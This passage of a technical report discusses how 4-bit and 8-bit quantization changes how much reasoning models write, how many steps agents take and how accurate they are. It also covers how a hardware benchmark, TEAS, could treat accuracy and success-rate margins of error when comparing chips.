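Compressed models may also write more before they answer. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-30B's written reasoning grew by 4–14% with three common methods of 4-bit compression and by 43% with simple rounding, while its accuracy stayed about the same. On one set of problems, a smaller 4-bit model took 292 seconds and the original took 285, even though 4-bit software can generate each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

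Some of this extra text is useless. According to *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), in up to 52% of their failures, the compressed models reached the right answer but didn't give it. Making the models less likely to use words such as "but" and "wait" shortened their reasoning by 12–23% without reducing accuracy.

The compression method matters as well as the number of bits. When *SteerDistill* (2026) tested a small model compressed to the same number of bits by different methods, the successful agents needed different numbers of steps and tool calls. The comparison is rough because each method succeeded on different tasks. For TEAS, this difference means that a label such as "4-bit" is not enough to identify the model a chip ran.

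Large models may lose very little accuracy in a 4-bit format. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that one such format, NVFP4, lowered the average score of a 375-billion-parameter model by 0.6 points and that of a 32-billion-parameter model by 1.1. These scores don't measure how many extra steps an agent would take.

Eight-bit models are usually safer. Jang and colleagues found no significant loss in score and no increase in the phone-company agents' errors. But Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Efficient Agents* that an 8-bit agent at Huawei generated tokens 45% faster, while its success rate fell from 88.2% to 61.7% and retries made it 70% slower to reach a solution. They don't name the model beside these results or explain the test in any detail. They may also have compressed the data passing through the model, which Jang and colleagues left at 16 bits. This one result justifies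 testing 8-bit models, but not avoiding them.

### Is a simple accuracy check enough?

A benchmark can enforce a strict accuracy check without including it in the score. *InferenceBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents speed up a model on one GPU, accepts a result only if the faster version keeps at least 95% of the original accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. Of 180 attempts, 34 failed this check or didn't complete it. With a similar threshold, TEAS's readers would know what "finished cleanly" means. The threshold would not catch an agent like the Gemma one, which kept its score while making many more failed calls, but timing whole tasks would show the extra work.

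There is also a good argument for leaving accuracy out of hardware comparisons, because when two chips run the same model at the same precision, any difference in their success rates is probably luck. With 64 tasks, a 60% success rate has a 12-point margin of error, which is a fifth of the rate. Dividing each chip's cost by its own success rate could therefore make equally good chips appear to differ by 20%.

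This argument doesn't cover chips that use different precisions. TEAS could deal with both problems by combining the results from every chip that runs the same model, compressed the same way, and dividing each chip's cost by the combined success rate. With ten chips and 64 tasks on each, the margin of error would fall from 12 points to about four. A chip whose agents failed far more often than the rest would need its own success rate, since overload or a software fault could be the cause.
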